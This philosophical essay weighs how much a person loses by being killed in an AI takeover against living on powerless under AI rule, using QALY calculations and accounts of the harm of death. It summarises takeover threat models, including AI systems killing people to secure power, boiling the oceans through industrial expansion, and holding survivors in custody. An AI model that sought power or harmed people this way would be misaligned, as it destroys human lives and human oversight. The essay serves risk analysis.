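# What Each Person Loses by Being Killed in an AI Takeover, Compared with Living On Without Power

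## Being killed, living on without power, and no takeover: the three outcomes compared

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. This might not end in human extinction, though many people who worry about a takeover expect it to. AI systems that had seized power might kill everyone, or they might leave most people alive with no further say in what happens. Humanity loses control in both cases, but a particular person living at the time dies in the first and lives on in the second, which raises the question of how much worse the first would be for her.

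How the three outcomes compare depends partly on what life under AI rule would be like, how long it would last, and what a person loses by dying. On the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because it takes away good life she would otherwise have had. The philosopher Jeff McMahan amends this account so that a future good counts for less when the person now has only weak ties to her later self. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus hold that death is no misfortune for the one who dies, since she is no longer there to suffer it. People who accept different accounts will disagree about how much a person would gain if AI systems let her live.

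Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." In his wording, deaths may or may not follow the loss of control.

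### Takeover, disempowerment and custody

"Takeover" here means any seizure of control by AI systems, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment means that people lose lasting control over their collective future. It could happen without a takeover, for instance if people willingly handed one decision after another to AI systems. Custody means living on after a takeover, with the AI systems deciding how one lives.

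The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans don't automatically lose power when AI systems gain it. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the capacity to get things done, which one party can gain while others gain it too. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients become healthier. Power over other people is different, because nobody can have it unless somebody is subject to it. So anyone who infers that humans will become powerless because AI systems will become powerful needs a further argument about how the AI systems would get their power or what they would do with it.

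Bales then distinguishes three things "disempowerment" might mean. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A good basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate the players, because he uses it with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, meaning the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and do something worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Any of these could occur without the others. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society on it while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity is disenfranchised at the scale of the galaxy, yet daily life may go very well. That would be disempowerment without custody, since the humans still decide how they live.

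Custody always involves disenfranchisement, and it always involves domination, at least in the sense that the AI systems could overrule people at any time. How far it involves incapacitation is open, and that may matter most to the person living through it, since few individuals have ever had much influence over civilisation. The online essay *Levels of Doom* observes that many people today feel both disempowered and OK, and suggests that this is why the word "doom" causes so much confusion. Some readers take it to mean extinction, while others include a future in which they would be powerless but fairly comfortable.

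Bales treats extinction as separate from all three forms, though he sees links. If people who care whether humanity continues no longer make the decisions that shape civilisation, one safeguard against extinction is gone. He also doubts the extreme scenarios. AI systems would have reason to dominate people only while they were strong enough to do so and still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Far stronger systems might have no use for people. Even then, systems with limited goals would need limited resources, and only goals that reach across long stretches of time and space would push AI systems to take everything that humans live on. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI will have such goals speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

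### Would a takeover kill the people alive at the time?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation. He also guesses that such a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, meaning the death of every human within 300 years. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

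Greenblatt sees several ways an AI takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill large numbers of people to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to make power easier to keep, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Once in control, AI systems might expand industry so fast that Earth became unlivable, for example by boiling the oceans. They might also kill people deliberately because of goals about humans they picked up in training, though he thinks this is unlikely.

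However, the AI systems would give up almost nothing by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month and lose the AI systems well under one billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very slight motivation might therefore be enough. The AI systems might care a little about humans for the humans' own sake. Or other powerful beings might care and offer something in return. These could be aliens the AI systems meet later, or parties they never meet but whose behaviour they can predict (acausal trade). Slight motivation could still fail if the AI systems were so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, or if several of them were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down. It could also fail through neglect, since very small priorities tend never to get done. And it would do little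 to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might bring a real advantage.

He gives an 85% chance that some slight motivation exists and a 20% chance that it isn't enough, so there is about a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including for the possibility that the AI systems care much more than slightly, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. Hostile goals add about 4%. If industrial expansion hasn't killed everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The overall chance of extinction is then about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

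Greenblatt's "half" is an average over very different futures, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. It is still the relevant number for one person, because someone whom the AI systems have no special reason to kill or spare has a chance of dying equal to the average share of people who die.

Greenblatt also counts a person as having died if AI systems rewired her brain without her informed consent, so that she became someone extremely different. He does the same for people whose brains AI systems scan and run as software, if on reflection those people wouldn't be fine with it. The ways of keeping people alive that take the fewest resources often preserve the least of their old lives. AI systems could wreck the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter, or keep them only as software for perhaps a trillionth of the available resources. The small amount of resources needed makes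 survival look more likely, but it gives little reason to expect that survivors would live well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI takeover to kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would develop goals only loosely related to their training and at odds with human survival, and would easily win any conflict with humans. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like modern methods "would be a death sentence". He accepts that an AI system that enjoyed having humans around would spare them, and in *But why would the AI kill us?* he compares this with horses, which outlived their economic usefulness because some people like them. But he says nobody yet knows how to make an AI system care about humans in that way.

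In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against the hope that slight caring would be enough. They say a preference for preserving humans would get mixed up with an AI system's other preferences. People who want to conserve nature might still edit child-killing mosquitoes out of it if they could, and an AI system might similarly want to edit humans. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go badly. An AI system might grant every wish, including somebody's wish that humanity be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put digital copies of them in a simulation ruled for ever by the first few to master it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and don't expect events to get even that far. They think happy humans in a "terrarium" would be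 a narrow and unlikely outcome.

Much of this is an argument that custody would be bad, which is a separate claim from nobody surviving. Part of the disagreement with Greenblatt is about definitions, because an edited humanity would largely fall under his definition of death. The substantive dispute is about how slight caring would affect an AI system's behaviour. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends her whole budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI system that mildly preferred a living Earth might likewise take the galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up the billionth. He conceded that AI systems which care only about the final arrangement of matter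 wouldn't have it. But he thinks the trait is quite natural, because even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce in a superintelligence, so his 85% is a guess about the point in dispute.

The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, put the chance that the human species continues past 2100 if humans are disempowered above 50% and maybe at 80% or more. He reasons that all of current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so only a tiny fraction of AI systems would need to care a little about humans. His estimate roughly agrees with Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction. Greenblatt's 50% measures something different, since a species can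 continue with only a few thousand members.

Another commenter on the same post, Linch, found a death rate of around 35% implausible and thought under 5% or over 95% more likely, even in a very violent takeover. John Clark Levin reached a similar view in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, where he estimates about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. He doubts that AI systems would kill billions as a side effect and then leave the rest alone. He expects that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI systems a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise enormously. He also notes that about half of fatal airliner crashes kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share. His tally puts a future in which a tiny fraction of humans live on in zoo-like conditions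 in the same category as extinction, which makes sense for counting the dead but doesn't show how many people would live on in custody.

If Linch and Levin are right about the shape of the distribution, a person in custody would probably be either one of billions or one of a handful, and their life could be quite different in each case.

### Measuring the loss to one person

Greenblatt remarks that, on typical worldviews, it shouldn't much change what anyone does whether expected deaths are 25% or 90% of people. That makes sense if the long-run future matters most, since a takeover would probably spoil it in both cases. It looks odd from a person-affecting standpoint, which judges outcomes only by how good or bad they are for particular people, because with about 8.2 billion people alive, the difference is more than five billion deaths. A person-affecting comparison of being killed with living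 on without power counts what each existing person gains or loses, and leaves out future generations and the AI systems themselves.

Comparing these outcomes requires a measure of how much a stretch of life is worth to the person living it. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply each year by a quality weight, so ten years at a weight of 0.5 come to 5 QALYs, as many as five years at a weight of 1. In health economics, a weight of 1 means full health. Here, 1 means an ordinary year, aches and worries included, 0 means a year that is neither better nor worse for the person than no year at all, and a negative weight means a year that is worse than none.

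The measure is crude because it treats the twentieth year in custody like the first and doesn't count freedom or the shape of a life as a whole separately. Whoever chooses the quality weight must first decide whether being ruled makes a life worse for someone who hardly notices it. But the measure does separate the length of a life from its quality, and custody might raise one while lowering the other.

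QALYs measure how bad a death is for the person who dies, not how wrong it is to kill her. In his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan explains the wrongness of killing a person partly by the respect that all persons are owed equally, whatever they have left to lose. Someone who murders a woman of ninety takes little time from her, but he still commits murder. So even if an old person would lose only a few QALYs, or someone in a wretched form of custody would lose none, it doesn't follow that AI systems or anybody else may kill them, or that developers may gamble with their lives. McMahan uses "persons" to mean beings with a fairly developed mental life, so his respect-based explanation doesn't cover newborns, a consequence he found troubling.

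### Three people and five outcomes

A fixed example shows where the philosophical accounts disagree. The example uses a newborn with 73 years left to live, a 30-year-old with 45 and an 80-year-old with 9. These spans are assumed, though they are close to current world averages. The quality weights are also assumed, and none of them is a forecast of how AI systems would treat anyone.

| Outcome | Quality weight per year | Newborn | 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
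|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 1 | 73 years | 45 years | 9 years |
| Custody for the ordinary span | 0.5 | 73 years | 45 years | 9 years |
| Long custody | 0.5 | 1,400 years | 1,400 years | 1,400 years |
| Bad custody | −0.25 | 73 years | 45 years | 9 years |
| Immediate painless death | none | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |

"No takeover" means an ordinary life of ordinary length, without any life extension that friendly AI systems might provide. The 1,400 years come from Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence, and are about the average lifespan if nobody aged and everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy young adult. "Bad custody" means a life in which each year is bad enough that the person would be better off without it. The example assumes an instant, painless death to separate the loss of life from pain and fear. A real takeover might kill people by pandemic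 or starvation, and their suffering before death would be a further harm that even an Epicurean could count.

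## The deprivation account: death is as bad as the life it takes away

All three people in the example die instantly and without pain, so the experience of dying can't make death bad for them. If death is still bad for them, it must be because they lose the years they would otherwise have lived. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) put this idea in the form that later writers have argued over. Nagel counts perception, desire, activity and thought among the goods of life, and holds that more of them is better than less. On his view, death is bad only because of the life lost, since nobody is there to be in a bad condition afterward. Bach had more life than Schubert because he lived longer, but it would be odd to claim that Shakespeare has suffered more death than Proust because he has been dead longer.

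Nagel adds that staying alive has no value for someone who never wakes up. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between immediate death and an immediate coma that lasts until death twenty years later. So if AI systems kept the 30-year-old's body alive but permanently unconscious, she would be no better off than if they had killed her.

A loss can also be bad for someone who doesn't notice it. Nagel imagines a brain injury that leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant, while a custodian satisfies the few desires he still has. The man doesn't mind, but Nagel thinks he has suffered a severe misfortune because of the person he was and could be now. By the same reasoning, a takeover could be a great loss for the survivors even if they were content afterwards. Death could also be a great loss for the person who dies, although she is no longer there to miss anything.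 Epicureans reject this last step.

### Subtracting one life from another

The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare two whole lives. McMahan, in his *Foreword* to the collection *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, traces this method to the philosopher Fred Feldman and calls it the life comparative account. It takes the value of the life someone would have had if she had not died this death and subtracts the value of the life she did have:

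loss = value of the longer life − value of the shorter life

Suppose the 30-year-old's life so far has been ordinary, with a quality weight of 1 throughout. Without a takeover she would live to 75, so her life would be worth 75 QALYs. If she is killed now, it is worth 30, and she loses 45. The 30 years she has already lived count in both totals and cancel, so her loss depends only on the years ahead. The newborn loses 73 QALYs and the 80-year-old loses 9.

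The years already lived cancel out only if death doesn't change their value. Someone who has spent ten years on a book might reasonably think that dying a month before finishing it would make those years less valuable. The example ignores this possibility, as do most versions of the calculation.

Now suppose the AI systems have already seized control, and the 30-year-old would have lived out her 45 years in custody at a weight of 0.5. The longer life is then worth 30 + 22.5 = 52.5, and being killed costs her 22.5. The losses for all three people, in QALYs, are:

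| | Newborn | 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed, compared with no takeover | 73 | 45 | 9 |
| Killed, compared with custody at weight 0.5 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Custody at weight 0.5, compared with no takeover | 36.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

The adult therefore loses 22.5 of her 45 because AI systems took over and made each of her remaining years half as good, and the other 22.5 because they then killed her.

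The parts are equal only because the weight is 0.5. At a weight of q, she loses 45 × (1 − q) to the takeover and 45 × q to the killing. If custody is nearly as good as ordinary life, say 0.9, the killing accounts for 40.5 of the 45 and the takeover for 4.5. If custody is barely worth having, say 0.1, the killing accounts for 4.5 and the takeover for 40.5. If the weight is below 0, she loses nothing by being killed and is spared bad years. So on this account, how much worse it is to be killed than to live on without power depends on how many years of custody she would get and how good they would be.

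The split also doesn't apply to anyone killed in a takeover attempt that fails. If the AI systems hadn't killed them, they would have gone on with ordinary lives, so the 30-year-old would lose the full 45 from the killing alone.

### Choosing the comparison outcome

Since the years already lived cancel, the size of her loss depends on the life she would have had. Nagel was inclined not to limit that life to a normal lifespan. Keats, who died at 24, clearly lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. But from the inside, Nagel says, a person's future has no fixed end, and the fact that everyone dies within a hundred years or so doesn't show that it wouldn't be good to live longer. He suspects that "a bad end is in store for us all." He also saw that we don't call blindness a misfortune for a mole, and that it isn't obvious how real a possibility must be before missing it counts as a loss.

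McMahan replies in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) that being able to imagine a future isn't enough. We can imagine wonderful futures for Tolstoy, or wretched ones that make his death at 82 look like a lucky escape, but imagining them doesn't settle how bad his death was. That depends on what would have happened to him if he had not died then. Where several futures were possible, McMahan suggests weighting the goods in each by how probable they were.

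If AI systems kill the 30-year-old after a takeover, her loss depends on how they would otherwise have treated her. If she would have had an even chance of custody at 0.5 and of bad custody at −0.25, her expected loss is half of 22.5 minus half of 11.25, or about 5.6. If they would have given her 1,400 years at 0.5, she loses 700. The newborn and the 80-year-old would also lose 700 if given the same 1,400 years.

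However, "what would have happened if she had not died" can mean several things. In McMahan's example, Mort dies at thirty of a haemorrhage caused by cancer. Without the haemorrhage, he would have lived a few more days in agony, so his death was perhaps a good thing. Without the cancer, he would have had a long life, so his death was a tragedy. When AI systems kill someone after a takeover, the takeover roughly corresponds to the cancer and the killing to the haemorrhage. Without the killing, she would have lived on in custody, and her loss is 22.5. Without the takeover as well, her loss is 45.

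Feldman chooses the comparison by similarity. Philosophers call a complete way things might have gone a possible world, and one is nearer than another if it is more like the actual world. On Feldman's account, a fact is bad for someone if she does worse in the nearest world where it holds than in the nearest world where it doesn't. For a person killed after a takeover, the nearest world in which she lives is presumably one where AI systems seize control exactly as they did and leave her alone. A world without the takeover would differ in far more ways. So Feldman's test compares her death with living on in custody, which gives the figure of 22.5.

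The philosopher Lars Bergström (2014) objects that the nearest world where someone doesn't die at a given moment is probably one where she dies a second earlier or later. The difference in value is then negligible, and hardly any death is bad. A defender can answer that the formula applies to facts, and there are many facts about any death. That she died at exactly noon may not matter, but that she died at thirty may matter a lot, because in the nearest world where she doesn't die at thirty she might live to be old. This answers the objection, but it requires choosing which fact about her death to evaluate.

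Ben Bradley, who also defends the deprivation account, accepts this kind of relativity. He judges how good or bad an event is by comparison with the nearest world without it, but he lets the relevant kind of similarity vary. On his version, 45 and 22.5 are both correct, each relative to a different way of filling out "if she had not died".

In *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, Matthew McClure proposes that a future is bad for someone if a better one was open to her at the time, and worse the further it falls short. He uses this principle instead of a comparison with the nearest world, so dying a second later is no longer the standard, because better futures were open too. But McClure does not settle what makes a future open. If only futures still possible just before the killing count, the future without a takeover is already gone, and the best one left is the best custody the AI systems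 could have given her.

### When something else would have killed her anyway

Suppose one AI system kills the 30-year-old, and a second would have killed her a week later. The plain subtraction gives a loss of one week, or about a hundredth of a QALY at the custody weight, which seems far too small. Oddly, if the first system had called off its attack and the second had killed her, with nothing else about to kill her, she would have lost 22.5 QALYs, even though she would still have died at thirty.

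Philosophers call such deaths overdetermined, and McMahan's 1988 paper discusses two cases. In the first, a bus kills Joe, who is 29 and a half, and Schmoe, who is 30. The autopsy shows that Joe had a silent disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan thinks Joe's death is less bad because Joe had less to lose, and that a bystander who knew this and could save only one of them should save Schmoe. In the second, a soldier named Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, Boris would have shot the officer seconds later. McMahan finds it unacceptable to conclude that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

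McMahan explains the difference by whether the causes are related. Ivan's and Boris's shots belong to the same chain of events, the battle and the war behind it, while the bus and the disease are unrelated. To judge a death overall, he proposes that we imagine that the entire chain of causes leading to it never happened, keep the laws of nature fixed, and ask how the person would then have fared. Without the Crimean War, the officer would have lived a long life. Joe would still have died within two months without the accident. Mort would have lived on without the cancer, so his death was a tragedy after all.

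On this proposal, someone killed in a successful takeover loses 45 rather than 22.5, because the takeover is part of the chain that led to her death. If the second AI system belonged to the same takeover, we leave both systems out of the comparison, as we do Boris, and she still loses 45. If it had nothing to do with the first, we keep it in, as we do Joe's disease, and she loses a week.

Real cases may not divide so neatly. If two companies race each other and each builds a system that tries to seize power, the race might be a cause of the first system's attack or only part of the background. McMahan needs this distinction because otherwise the causal chain behind the officer's death would include Ivan's birth and the oxygen Ivan breathed. McMahan admits that he has no analysis of the distinction and relies on an intuitive sense of what counts as a cause. In the race, whether a victim loses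 45 QALYs or a fiftieth of one would depend on that intuition.

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan still maintains that an overdetermined death takes little from the person who dies. *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a critique of that book, gives the case of a murderer who kills a man whom hired killers would have killed later the same day. Surely, it objects, the victim suffers as much harm as if the hired killers had killed him. McMahan replies that anyone who says so must also suppose that the hired killers would not have killed him. But a bus might have hit the man a week later, and something else might have killed him after that, and it is hard to see where to stop removing causes of death. Stopping at a normal lifespan gives bad results in some cases, and so does stopping at the longest possible one. McMahan calls this the problem of the terminus.

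The critique offers a different account, in which death harms a person by destroying her vital powers, the basic abilities on which all her others depend. Losing them is a harm whether or not a second killer is waiting, and it is roughly the same harm for everybody. Someone with twenty years ahead of her is more *unfortunate* to die than someone with ten, but death harms them equally. The account therefore handles the case of the second AI system. It helps much less in comparing death with custody, because a person in custody keeps her vital powers, and the account gives no way to weigh the loss of those powers against forty years of being ruled.

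### How bad the death was, and how much to lament it

McMahan also draws a distinction, but a different one. Joe's mother would get little comfort from the autopsy. She might reason that dying of the disease at thirty would have been a tragedy, so dying even younger can hardly be less tragic. McMahan thinks she is right to grieve as much as before. The bus took two months of life from Joe, but his great misfortune was that he had no future, which the bus and the disease together caused.

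McMahan accepts that everyone suffers a misfortune of the same kind as Joe's, since ageing and disease would soon kill anyone who escaped a particular accident. But he thinks pity should depend on what a person could reasonably have expected from life. On this view, Joe deserves more pity than a man who dies at the limits of old age, because Joe did not get his share of life.

McMahan tests this on Faust and Fred, two old men with equally good lives behind them. Faust drinks an elixir that makes him eighteen again, and the next day a bus kills them both. Faust loses far more by dying, but McMahan doesn't think he is the more unfortunate man overall, because Fred never got the elixir. The 80-year-old would be in Faust's position if AI systems offered her centuries of life and then killed her the following morning. The subtraction would put her loss at hundreds of QALYs. It is much less clear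 that she deserves more pity than a neighbour who died the day before the offer.

On McMahan's respect-based explanation, killing someone is no less wrong when they would otherwise have lived only a few more weeks. So a developer whose system killed people could not excuse the killings by arguing that a rival's system would have killed the victims within the month, even if that were true.

So the correct figure depends on what somebody wants to know. McMahan uses his overall verdict to judge how bad a death was, all told, and a narrower comparison to make decisions. Mort's doctors, deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage, should compare his death with the days of agony that would follow if they prevented it, because they cannot stop the cancer.

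A government deciding whether companies may build a dangerous system can still prevent a takeover, so it should compare death and custody with no takeover. On that comparison, the 30-year-old loses 45 if she is killed and 22.5 if she is kept in custody. Someone who can influence only what AI systems do once they are in charge, for instance by training them to care a little about humans, should use the difference between death and custody, which is 22.5. Someone who can stop only one of two unconnected AI systems gains her a week.

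The government's comparison also helps show how much the death rate affects each person's expected loss. If half of all people die in a takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, and the rest live in custody at a quality weight of 0.5, a 30-year-old with an average chance of dying loses 33.75 QALYs in expectation. She loses about 28 if a quarter die and about 43 if nine in ten die. Even if nobody died, she would lose 22.5. On these assumed weights, raising the death rate from 25% to 90% adds about 15 QALYs to her expected loss, or about a third of the QALYs she has left.

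### Dying at the same time as everyone else

Some of the takeovers in those estimates kill everybody. Strangely, the nearest-world test makes each of these deaths look less bad. Suppose AI systems kill all humans within an hour, and in the nearest world where the 30-year-old survives, everyone else still dies. If she would have lived five years alone at a weight of 0.1, she loses half a QALY by dying. The same goes for each of the other 8.2 billion people, so by this test nobody loses much.

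This is another case of overdetermination, but here the deaths of others, rather than a second killer, have ruined the life she would have had. McMahan's proposal avoids the result. One decision killed everyone, so if we imagine away the causes of her death, her family and the rest of the world survive too. She therefore loses 45, the same as if she alone had died.

Dying together might still change what she suffers in other ways. People who know that everyone is about to die can't take comfort in knowing that their children will live or that someone will carry on their work, so their despair could be worse than in any ordinary disaster. Death without warning would spare them this. Nobody would be left to grieve either, so one of the usual harms of a death to others would disappear.

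McMahan argues that if death can be bad for someone who no longer exists, later events probably can be too, such as the ruin of her life's work. The way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that nothing is bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Anyone who accepts harms after death should count each person's loss as greater if nothing she cared about survives. But a takeover that spared her might wreck the same projects while she watched.

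Many people think extinction is worse than all of this together. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents everything that might have come afterwards. A person-affecting comparison leaves out that lost future and treats the last 1% as about 82 million more deaths, each as bad for the person who dies as any of the others.

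Some philosophers hold views on which how bad extinction would be depends almost entirely on what each existing person loses. Jan Narveson held that if people freely chose to have no more children, there would be nothing bad about the end of humanity. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a related conclusion about right and wrong from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction that involved no involuntary harm to the interests of people alive now. Extinction by AI takeover would clearly fail that test because of what it did to existing people.

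### The newborn's loss

The newborn loses the most, whether the comparison is no takeover or custody for the ordinary span. Her loss, 73 or 36.5 respectively, is about 1.6 times the 30-year-old's and eight times the 80-year-old's. McMahan regards this as a serious objection to the life comparative account, which implies that the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist, when the most life lies ahead. If people begin to exist at conception, as many believe, the account implies that the worst deaths are those of embryos a few hours old.

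Health statisticians have run into the same problem. McMahan recounts in the *Foreword* that the Global Burden of Disease Study, led by Christopher Murray to measure the harm diseases do worldwide, at first adjusted its figures for age and discounted future years. This made an adolescent's death count for more than a newborn's. Murray and his colleagues later dropped both adjustments. A death just after birth then counted as a substantially greater loss than a death at twenty, while a death just before birth counted as no loss at all. McMahan finds the second result as hard to defend as the first, because the fetus and the newborn are the same individual. Governments that relied on these figures would spend much more of their health budgets on preventing deaths in early infancy, and less on older children and young adults.

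Someone could accept that the newborn loses the most. She does have the longest life ahead of her, and perhaps an adolescent's death seems worse partly because more people have known and loved him. But the subtraction is supposed to measure the loss to the one who dies, and many people still think the adolescent loses more when they set aside everyone else's grief. He has plans and knows he has a future. McMahan concludes that the number of good years ahead can't be the whole measure, and that a newborn's 73 years should count for much less because so little connects her to the woman who would have lived them.

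## The time-relative interest account: how closely you are tied to your future

The newborn and the woman she would have become are the same individual. So if the newborn's 73 years count for less because so little connects the two, being the same individual can't be the whole reason a future matters to someone. McMahan takes an argument for this claim from Parfit and bases his account on it.

### Why identity might not be what matters

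On the traditional view of self-interest, a person has a special reason to care about certain future pleasures and pains because she will be the one who has them. Parfit attacked this view with an imaginary case called Division, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023). One of three identical triplets has a fatally injured body. His two brothers have lost their cerebral hemispheres, the halves of the brain that support thought and memory, but their bodies and brain stems still work. A surgeon moves one of the injured triplet's hemispheres into each brother's head. Both hemispheres stay conscious throughout, and each of the two resulting people has the injured triplet's memories, beliefs and character.

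People can survive the loss of a whole hemisphere, so if the surgeon had moved one and destroyed the other, the man would presumably have survived in that brother's body. When both transplants succeed, he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people who will live separate lives. He can't be just one of them either, because neither has a better claim to be him. So he seems to have ceased to exist. Yet Parfit thinks he has lost very little, because his relation to each of them contains most of what matters in survival. Before the operation, it would have been rational for him to care about both futures the way people care about their own, although strictly neither would be his.

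Division is hypothetical, and in real life identity never separates so cleanly from the relations that normally go with it. The case matters because identity is all or nothing, while those relations come in degrees. If identity were the basis of self-concern, it would be rational to care equally about every part of one's future. If the relations are the basis, it can be rational to care less about the parts to which one has weaker ties.

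McKerlie (2005), in a review essay that shares the title of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, points out that division on its own doesn't show that concern should shrink as the ties weaken. Parfit thinks personal identity consists in psychological ties, so he has a natural reason to care less when they weaken. McMahan thinks a person lasts as long as enough of the same brain can support consciousness, which may be true even when the psychological ties are almost gone. He therefore needs a separate reason to give those ties weight, and he draws it from examples, chiefly a treatment that would save someone's life but wipe out her memory and transform her character. He expects most people at least to hesitate over it. Someone who would gladly take the treatment has little reason to accept the rest of the account.

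### The ties themselves

"Prudential unity relations" is McMahan's term for the relations that make it rational to care about one's own future. Psychological connections are direct links between a person's mental states at two times, such as an experience and a later memory of it, a desire and its later fulfilment, or a belief that lasts. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. An old woman may have forgotten her first day at school, but she remembers being 30, and at 30 she remembered that day.

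The last relation is continuity of consciousness, which holds as long as the brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, even through periods of unconsciousness. McMahan imagines that a process will erase all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain stays conscious, and that someone will then torture his body. It seems rational for him to fear the torture, so this relation must justify some concern about his future. But he thinks it justifies much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits, especially distant ones.

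According to a passage of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* quoted in Millum's *Age and Death* (2015), the strength of a person's psychological ties between two times depends on how much of her mental life lasts from one to the other, how rich that mental life is, and how far the earlier and later states refer to each other, as a memory refers to an experience. A newborn's ties to her future are weak on all three counts. She doesn't know she has a future, so she has no hopes or plans for it, and as an adult she will remember nothing of her infancy. McMahan writes that it is almost as if the future an infant loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else". *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains that, on this account, death does no harm to an early embryo because it has no psychology at all, while a newborn has some slight connection to her adult self and so loses at least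 a little.

### From ties to the size of a loss

An interest, in McMahan's sense, is a stake in something, whether or not the person ever thinks about it. The strength of someone's interest in a later benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly the prudential unity relations tie her now to herself at that later time. Interests are therefore "time-relative", so a year of good life at 70 may matter a great deal to a woman of 69 and less to the same woman at 20. Death is a misfortune for her to the extent that it defeats the interest she has, when she dies, in the life ahead of her.

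McMahan's 2023 essay calls this strength a function of the two variables and gives no numerical formula. Dossena (2024), in *O dano da morte*, reports that *The Ethics of Killing* multiplies the value of a future event by a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the strength of the ties. A multiplier by itself doesn't fix how strong a newborn's ties are or how fast anybody's ties fade. The calculation here stipulates both, and it is only one way to model the account:

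loss = the sum, over all the years lost, of quality weight × tie to that year

Suppose the two adults start with a tie of 1 and the newborn with a tie of 0.1, and all ties fade continuously at 2% a year. A tie of 1 is then 0.82 after ten years and about half after 35. Adding up the fading ties over T lost years gives

loss = quality weight × starting tie × (1 − e^(−0.02 × T)) ÷ 0.02

For the 30-year-old, T is 45 and e^(−0.9) is about 0.407, so losing an ordinary life costs her 0.593 ÷ 0.02, or 29.7. The losses in QALYs, before and after weighting, are:

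| | Newborn | 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed, compared with no takeover, unweighted | 73 | 45 | 9 |
| Killed, compared with no takeover, weighted by ties | 3.8 | 29.7 | 8.2 |
| Killed, compared with custody at weight 0.5, weighted by ties | 1.9 | 14.8 | 4.1 |

The newborn's loss goes from the largest to the smallest, and the 30-year-old now loses the most. Fading reduces the 30-year-old's loss of 45 by a third and the 80-year-old's loss of 9 by less than a tenth, because the 80-year-old has no distant future to lose.

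Being killed after the takeover still accounts for half of what each of them loses. A weak tie to the future discounts all the goods in it by the same proportion, whether the person would enjoy them in custody or in freedom, so it doesn't change the share of her total loss that comes from the killing. That share would change if custody lasted much longer than an ordinary life, or if it changed her so much that it weakened the tie itself.

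### How far the ranking depends on the chosen weights

The starting tie of 0.1 is a guess. Millum uses 0.25 for a newborn in his illustrations and calls the choice arbitrary. The table gives the loss from being killed, compared with no takeover, for both starting ties and three rates of fading.

| Fading per year | Newborn, tie 0.1 | Newborn, tie 0.25 | 30-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
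| None | 7.3 | 18.3 | 45 | 9 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 9.6 | 29.7 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 7.2 |

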